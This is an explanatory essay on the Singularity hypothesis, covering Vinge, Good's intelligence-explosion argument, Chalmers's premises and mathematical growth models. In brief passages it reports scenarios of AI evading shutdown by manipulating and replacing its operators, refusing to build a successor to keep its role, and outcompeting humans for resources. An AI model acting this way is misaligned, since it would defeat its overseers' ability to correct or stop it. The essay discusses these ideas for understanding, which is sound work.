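# The Singularity hypothesis and its link to transhumanist and cosmist visions of artificial superintelligence

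## Three meanings of the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which machines far more intelligent than humans change the world in ways no one can now foresee. The best-known argument for expecting it is that machines able to design better machines would build successors more intelligent than themselves, those successors would do the same, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Universities mostly ignored it, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observed in *The Singularity* that the discussion had gone on largely in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside academia.

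Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that does roughly the full range of human intellectual work at about human level. A superintelligence is a machine far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task; Chalmers suggested a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. In recursive self-improvement, AI does some or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. An intelligence explosion is a series of machine generations, each designing a more intelligent successor, until machines far surpass human intelligence. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the Singularity as the end state.

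Many writers use the term "Singularity" differently. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, some of them nearly opposite. One group of writers uses it for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines it as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, which is broad enough to describe the Industrial Revolution too. But most of the serious discussion concerns three claims, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separated in a short essay, giving each a modest and a strong form.

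The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In its modest form, the claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. This loop does not require AI, since people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved intelligence to design the next interfaces. In the strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

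Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician at San Diego State University, claimed that human brains have produced all the social and technical progress of the past hundred thousand years, and that a future shaped by smarter minds will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at its level.

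The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the claim about accelerating change, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the coming decades will bring more change than the last ones did, and more than people expect, because each technology helps produce the next. The strong form adds that technical change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including AI, will arrive.

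Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that humans cannot predict what happens after that point. The forecast also contradicts the strong version of Good's idea, in which progress should depart from the earlier trend once machines take over the designing. Evidence for one claim may therefore not support the others. If a hardware trend held for another thirty years, it would support Kurzweil but would not show whether machines had begun designing better machines.

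The modest claims can also be true independently of one another. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick and others, 1998) imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, meaning machinery that can assemble almost any object molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain a huge problem, and the contributor expected no Singularity. This scenario has fast progress without self-improvement. Sandberg formalised a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which even superintelligence arrives without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as *a* + *bt*. People are poor at distinguishing degrees of intelligence below their own level, so the machines all seem equally dull for a long time. When machine intelligence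 then passes through the narrow human range, observers would report a sudden leap, even though its growth rate had not changed.

An intelligence explosion also need not make the future wholly unpredictable. The same 1998 contributor thought it reasonable to expect that a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that several competing superintelligences would behave in some respects as economists would predict. The builders' values might allow more detailed predictions, since a being that powerful would reshape the world to suit its own values, but the contributor granted that these predictions would fail if the builders made a mistake and the machine ended up with different values. Similarly, in the chess example, a weak player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict with some confidence who will win.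 If it were strictly impossible to know anything about life after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because the effects of present actions on it would be unforeseeable.

### Where the word came from

*John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician, brought the word "singularity" into the discussion. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. It is Ulam's summary of the conversation, without a date or quotation marks, and does not make clear which of them used the word, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own statement.

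Vinge added intelligent machines to the idea. According to a 2001 interview quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* entry for *Singularity*, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, when it occurred to him that things would become very different soon after anyone built an intelligence equal to the human one. He then used it in a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, the earliest printed use that the dictionary's editors have found. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he pointed to his fellow science fiction writers, who he thought could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead,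 he thought, an author needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its full form at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which most authors cite as "The Coming Technological Singularity", he argued that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence and that the human era would end shortly after. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth.

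Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might develop computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity. The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one would succeed, but by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would hold up all three. He acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the result could be a golden age of very powerful hardware in which nothing ever woke up.

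Vinge devotes much of the essay to computer networks and human-computer interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification. In his version, altered people may therefore bring about the Singularity. He thought amplification was very likely an easier route than AI alone because it builds on a human mind, which already works. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of one human and one computer. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, because a few amplified individuals might form a sinister elite and because evolution has given humans a deadly attitude to competition that a machine designed from scratch might lack.

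Vinge argued that forecasting would fail at that point partly because change would become so fast. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, including the creation of yet more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. Speed alone is a fairly weak obstacle to prediction, however, since a human mind running a million times faster is still a human mind. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" and put more weight on strong superhumanity, a difference in quality. Even a thousand years of sped-up thought would probably give a dog no human insight, and he thought people might be similarly limited compared with what comes after them. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than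 speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. Concepts such as self and death, which people use to describe any future, would then no longer apply well.

Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for this second obstacle. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he added that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. The comparison proves little, because a flatworm cannot reason about anything, while people reason with some success about many things they could never do themselves. Vinge's practice was also more moderate than the comparison suggests. His 1993 essay makes quite a few predictions, including that automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs as the Singularity approached and that human extinction was one possible result.

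Vinge distinguished his idea from those of his predecessors. He read Ulam's report to mean that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential to the Singularity, and ordinary progress without it would produce only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits.

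### The mathematical sense and the black hole

Vinge drew on two sciences for his metaphor, and they give it different meanings. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity property is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite. The function |*x*|, for example, has a sharp corner at zero, where it has no derivative, but its value there is simply zero. Other functions do grow without bound, as 1/(*T* − *t*) does when the time *t* approaches the date *T*. An exponential curve is finite at every date and, after rescaling, looks the same from every point on it, so steady exponential progress of the kind that Kurzweil's followers plot contains no singularity in the mathematical sense.

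Chalmers prefers a core sense of "Singularity" that refers only to Good's intelligence explosion. Only the sense he calls "very strict" requires speed and intelligence to reach infinity. According to Sandberg, few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, and he complained that critics still dismiss the whole idea as unphysical because they take the name literally. That objection can be set aside, since growth may stop well short of infinity and still produce machines far more intelligent than any human.

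The meaning taken from physics concerns the limits of knowledge. The known laws of physics fail at the centre of a black hole, and no light returns from behind the event horizon that surrounds it. The Long Now Foundation, introducing Vinge's use of the metaphor, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict both break down at the centre. Vinge's claim resembles the horizon at least as much as the centre, which is presumably why Yudkowsky named that school of thought "Event Horizon". But Vinge's barrier depends on how much the observer can understand, whereas an event horizon hides what lies behind it from every outside observer, however intelligent. His 2005 slides describe what comes after the Singularity only as "less knowable/predictable than before".

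### Expecting it and wanting it

The claims so far are about what will happen, but several movements also hold views about what ought to happen. A singularitarian expects a Singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about or to make it go well. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Cosmism refers to two related currents. Russian cosmism, which began in the late nineteenth century, called for the conquest of death and the settlement of space. Modern cosmism, a current in writing on AI since about 2000, has as its goal the growth of mind, including machine minds, through the universe.

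People can expect a Singularity without hoping for one. Vinge, for all his optimism about technology, wrote in 1993 that he would sometimes feel more comfortable watching these events from a distance of a thousand years. A transhumanist may also want a much longer life and expect no intelligence explosion at all. In practice, people often mix the two. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the novelist David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long line of dreams of transcendence in which bright people have put their faith, from prayer to eugenics to space colonies. He then said he believed a Singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". That is a reason to want a Singularity, but not to expect one. The opposite mistake is as common. Yudkowsky complained of readers who dismiss the subject as a religion for geeks without engaging with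 any of its three theses. Whether the argument for a Singularity is sound is a separate question from why people want its conclusion to be true.

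## Good's argument, premise by premise

Good set out his argument in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and afterwards on early computers at Manchester.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design better machines. He had no doubt that this would lead to an intelligence explosion and leave people far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under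 control".

The proviso applies only to the claim about the last invention, since a disobedient machine could start an explosion just as well as a docile one. The proviso is also demanding, because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Vinge included it when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers ends his quotation just before it.

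Good was more worried about control in other writings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes a version of the argument that Good published in 1959. He already used the word "explosion" there, and wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he argued that people could not rely on switching the machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. According to his assistant, he wrote in 1998 that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

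Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain, and the explosion argument does not depend on that part. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel, and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He proposed that each artificial synapse should have a small chance of strengthening by one step after a successful use and a small chance of weakening after a long idle period. He adapted a theory of memory and meaning from the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which groups of neurons that fire together leave smaller groups active afterward.

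Good also estimated the machine's monetary value. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth 100 billion pounds or more to the world. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he also accepts that it might make the human race redundant.

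### What the passage leaves unstated

Good's argument is short because he leaves out most of its premises. To get from his definition to an explosion, a reader has to add at least the following:

- Intelligence is something that people and machines both have, in amounts that one can compare.
- People will at some point build an ultraintelligent machine.
- A machine that designs better than people do can design a machine better than itself.
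- The new machine can do the same, and so can its successors.
- The gains do not shrink so quickly that they add up to very little.
- Each new machine arrives soon after the last.
- The machines, or the people in charge of them, want the next machine and have the resources to build it.

By Good's definition, the machine is already close to a superintelligence before the explosion begins, and he says very little about how people would get that far from a machine of ordinary human ability. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he did not explain where that figure came from.

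Good discussed whether the machine would want a successor. He cited a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought that this machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. His answer covers a machine that fears replacement, but not one that has no interest in becoming more intelligent.

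Chalmers supplies the step from designing better than people to designing something better than oneself. If people designed the first machine, it is one of the machines people can design. A ​better designer than people can design something more intelligent than the best machine they could design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. This works only if "better designer" means one that can produce a more intelligent machine. An AI that produced the same designs as human engineers in a thousandth of the time would also be a better designer in an ordinary sense, but its machines would be no more intelligent than theirs.

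*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left implicit the repetition of machines designing better machines. The paper's definition of recursive self-improvement covers cases in which intelligence explodes, progress becomes several times faster, or the gains soon fizzle out. So even if machines design their successors, an explosion is only one possible result.

### Chalmers's three premises

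Chalmers reconstructed the argument so that opponents would have to say which premise they deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
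3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. These limits are generous, since most advocates of the Singularity, including Good, expected it within decades.

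Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. In the emulation argument, he reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. Roger Penrose, for example, denies that a computer could do this, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since the argument does not require an ordinary computer. Others, such as John Searle, hold that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which seems fair, since a machine that designs better machines would change the world whether or not it understood them. The remaining objection is that something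 non-physical helps to run the brain and that no machine could copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question settled.

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do so much faster. This argument is weaker than it looks because anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to produce. Copying evolution may also require enormous computing power. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that computers would need more than a century of progress at the rate of Moore's law to match all the computation behind the evolution of intelligence. That still fits within Chalmers's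 "centuries", and engineers may find shortcuts, but the evolutionary argument offers little support for expecting AI within decades.

Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not let parents produce geniuses. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

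By this standard, brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original. This causes some trouble for Chalmers, since emulation is one of his two main reasons for expecting AI. He replies that emulations running on fast hardware, or in large groups, would help researchers find an extendible method, and that researchers could also modify the emulated brains. This is plausible, but it adds another step to the argument. A method that is "easily improved" may also fall short of what the premise needs. AI begins at the level of an average human and AI+ begins above the most intelligent one, so a method might allow several improvements without reaching AI+.

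### The proportionality thesis

The third premise contains Good's explosion. Chalmers imagines a sequence of machines, each created by the one before it, and calls one machine "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap between them is at least as large as the gap between the first AI+ and its creator. He assumes that if one machine is significantly more intelligent than another, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any the other could create. Because each machine is itself something its predecessor could create, each can make a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, and the sequence continues to superintelligence.

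The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. He also gives a more exact version that does not mention intelligence. Let *G*(*x*) measure some capacity of a system *x*, such as programming ability, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest value of *G* that *x* could give to a system it creates. The argument requires that people can create a system with more of the capacity than they have, and that whenever system *a* has more of the capacity than system *b*, the ratio *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) is at least as large as *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*). If the first machine has *r* times the human value, each later machine can have at least *r* times its creator's value, so after *n* generations the value can reach at least *rⁿ* times the human level.

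Without this thesis, intelligence could level off even if each generation is better than the last. Suppose that every machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator. Intelligence multiplies by about 2.6 after 10 generations and by more than 100 after 49, and it keeps growing without limit. Now suppose that the gain halves every time, as in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, so that the first machine gains 10%, the next 5% and the next 2.5%. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... levels off at about 1.21. Every machine is still more intelligent than its creator, but however long the sequence continues, none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the system that started it.

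In one intermediate case, the gain in each generation is 10% divided by the number of the generation, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double.

| Generations | 10% each time | Gain halves each time | 10% divided by generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
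| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Without end | no limit | 1.21 | no limit |

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural problem for the argument, but he expects returns to grow if anything. He says that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing was chosen for his achievements and so doesn't show what a typical increase in ability would produce. Comparing two humans also reveals little about returns above the human range.

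Percentages also depend on the scale. Chalmers admits that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows that rescaling can also produce an explosion. In a world that consisted only of chess, perfect play would be the highest possible intelligence, which could be given the value 1. A program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1 does not explode. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − *I*), the same program reaches infinity at a finite date. Hutter thinks the first scale is more natural, because a program just short of perfect play is only slightly worse than a perfect one. As Chalmers says, the proportionality thesis therefore needs a scale that matches what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

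The chess example also raises the question of whether intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter, a computer scientist, had earlier worked on a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition gives every agent a score between zero and one, and only a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run, reaches the maximum. Such a limit would rule out an intelligence explosion only if people were already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, though he cannot exclude it, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to the maximum.

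The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected to the repeated step. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (Prinz, 2012), he argued that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because it would imply that the Singularity already exists. That conclusion seems to require the step to hold for intelligent systems everywhere, whereas Chalmers's argument needs it to hold for only one type of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

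### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers distinguishes structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion from correlation obstacles. A structural obstacle prevents the capacity from amplifying itself, because intelligence has a limit, because people cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves, or because returns diminish. A correlation obstacle arises when one capacity explodes but the ones people care about do not grow with it. For example, machines might become extraordinarily good at programming but no better at making peace. Chalmers replies that good designers might still be able to create other systems with the missing abilities.

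Defeaters in his sense leave the capacity intact but stop anyone from using it. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or the machines might see that creating successors is not in their interest, as the machine in Good's story does. The argument's conclusion assumes there are no defeaters, so a war that ended AI research would not show that the argument was wrong, whereas steeply diminishing returns would.

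Chalmers acknowledges that a lack of resources could count either as a circumstance that stops a machine from using its capacity or as a sign that it never had the capacity. He also notes that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of resources. If each generation of machines needed ten times as much electricity as the last, a defender could call the resulting shortage a defeater and say that the argument still stood, but there would be no superintelligence. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, though he gives no figures.

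Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, and Hutter agrees, although neither thinks they are likely to stop a Singularity. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ that strongly wanted more intelligent successors could overcome everyone else's reluctance, but only if it were the first AI+, since earlier machines might otherwise be able to stop it.

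### Intelligence and speed

An intelligence explosion is different from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster without necessarily thinking better. Chalmers traces the idea of a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, and that AIs as capable as human researchers take over the design of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years. The twentieth would take about two minutes. Physical limits and the time needed to build anything would stop the process long before then, but machines could still become far faster than people.

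An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. If each generation is 10% more intelligent but always takes two years, the hundredfold increase in the table takes 98 years, which is hard to call an explosion. If speed doubles each time while the gains in intelligence keep halving, infinitely many generations arrive within four years, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designers. Chalmers points out that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a huge gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. The thesis about proportional gains does not by itself support his claim that superintelligence would arrive "soon after" AI+. He also needs the premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

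Hutter asked what such an explosion would look like to different observers. He imagined a society of simulated minds running on computers that keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing. If they can see the physical world outside, it appears to slow almost to a stop. If the extra power goes into adding more minds, each individual remains as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter doubts that this would continue without limit.

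People outside could at first record the simulated society and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might be unable to distinguish its output from random noise, partly because perfectly compressed information looks random. If the computers used a fixed amount of matter and only became more efficient, people could watch from a safe distance. If the computers spread by converting more matter into computers, people would have to compete with them for resources, and Hutter expects that people would lose and be unable to escape.

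Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, from inside or outside. This conclusion depends heavily on his use of a sealed simulated world. Good's machines design other machines in the physical world, and at least early in the process, people could give each generation the same problems and compare the results. Hutter also allows that outsiders might see intelligence increase up to a point.

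Hutter's analysis of a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not is more relevant to Good's argument. Such a mind can think longer about each observation, but it receives fewer observations per hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much it can work out from limited information. A machine that designs other machines would be in this position if it had to build and test its designs. Even if it thought a million times faster than a human engineer, its factories and experiments would not speed up by the same factor.

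### Which premises carry the weight

The argument does not depend entirely on people building human-level AI. Chalmers notes that the process could begin with a system far below human intelligence, as long as it could improve itself or design better systems. The version about programming ability also holds up if there is no such thing as general intelligence. The first two premises describe the most plausible way for an explosion to begin, since humans are the clearest case of a system that might be able to start one, but an explosion does not strictly require these premises.

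An explosion requires something like the proportionality thesis. If returns diminish steeply enough, intelligence can level off just above where it began, even if every other premise is true. Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with an intuition about breakthroughs and the example of Turing, which is weak support for the premise the argument most depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad later directed his objections at this part of the argument.

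The relevant ability is the ability to produce better AI, so evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable in general does not settle the matter. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar distinction to Yudkowsky, who reserved "recursive self-improvement" for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve rather than its performance on tasks. A new model might solve 10% more problems in medicine or law and be no better at designing its successor. The useful evidence would be a measurement, over several generations, of how much each improvement in AI increases the next one. The gains would not have to continue forever. If a hundredfold increase on some scale counted as superintelligence, 49 generations of 10% gains would be enough.

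## How fast the feedback could run

Whether machines designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much more capable each generation is than the last and how soon it arrives. Researchers have modelled this feedback mathematically since at least 1985. Most models describe how fast capability rises at each moment and leave out the time it takes to build the next system. A paper from August 2026 argues that this omission makes infinite growth look easier to reach than it is.

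### Early speed-up models

In Chalmers's speed explosion, successive doublings of computer speed take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, for a total of four years. This is a simplified version of the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), in which the number of artificial researchers depends on how much money people spend on them.

He set the size of the human computer science community at 1 and assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. Spending on AI enlarges the community, and each dollar adds more as computing gets cheaper. Costs in turn fall at a rate proportional to the size of the community, so once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the cost halves every two years. If *c* is the size of the community, *R* the yearly spending and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, the equations are:

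d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

The constant 0.173 is (ln 2)/4, so *x* doubles every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. With any positive spending, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. If one year's spending at the starting price buys as much computing as the whole human community represents (*R* = 1), *c* gets there in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold adds only 17 years because computing keeps getting cheaper.

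Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his equivalent of the whole profession, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of ordinary progress would reduce that to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. His own equations relied on costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

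In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) left money out and related computer speed to the world's stock of knowledge. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then in the equations speed becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens if humans keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them, although growth at first looks like an ordinary exponential.

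Moravec considered his first assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through a larger stock takes more computing, so he tried weaker ones. If computing speed is merely proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If speed grows as the square of knowledge, for instance because better knowledge leads both to faster computers and to more of them, growth again reaches infinity. He was surprised that the threshold for reaching infinity lay between two such modest assumptions.

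### The power law

Many later models express the feedback in one equation, in which the sign ^ marks a power:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is some measure of AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* determines how much faster progress becomes as AI improves. At *r* = 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress, so capability rises in a straight line. At *r* = 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of progress, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Between 0 and 1, progress still speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Capability in the model therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

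*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives a solution that makes it easy to find when capability becomes infinite. If *A* and *k* both start at 1 and the exponent is (*n* + 1)/*n*, capability after *t* years is (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which becomes infinite in year *n*. An exponent of 1.2, or 6/5, therefore gives infinite capability in year 5, while an exponent of 0.8 gives only 32 times the starting capability by then.

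| Year | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30 | 134 | 312 million |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the fastest of the three is only about 20% ahead of the slowest. Small changes in the exponent also greatly change when the curve reaches infinity. It does so in year 50 if the exponent is 1.02, in year 1,000 if it is 1.001, and never if it is exactly 1.

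A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the research group Forethought gives the example of the world economy, which turns part of its output into new machines and buildings that produce more output. Despite this loop, growth accelerates only if each doubling of inputs takes less time than the one before, even though it has to add twice as much.

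### Deriving the exponent

Several recent models take the exponent from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord goes through the derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In Jones's theory, technology *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, describes crowding. Twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The parameter β, which is greater than 0, describes how much harder ideas are to find once researchers have found the easier ones.

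With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that it has nevertheless grown exponentially because better technology has supported a growing population, which has supplied more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI systems do research as well as people, and let *A* stand for their computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing produces. The amount of research labour is then the total computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

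d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the power law again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement in efficiency makes the next one harder to find, but it also lets the same computers run more researchers. Growth is singular if the second effect is stronger, that is, if λ > β.

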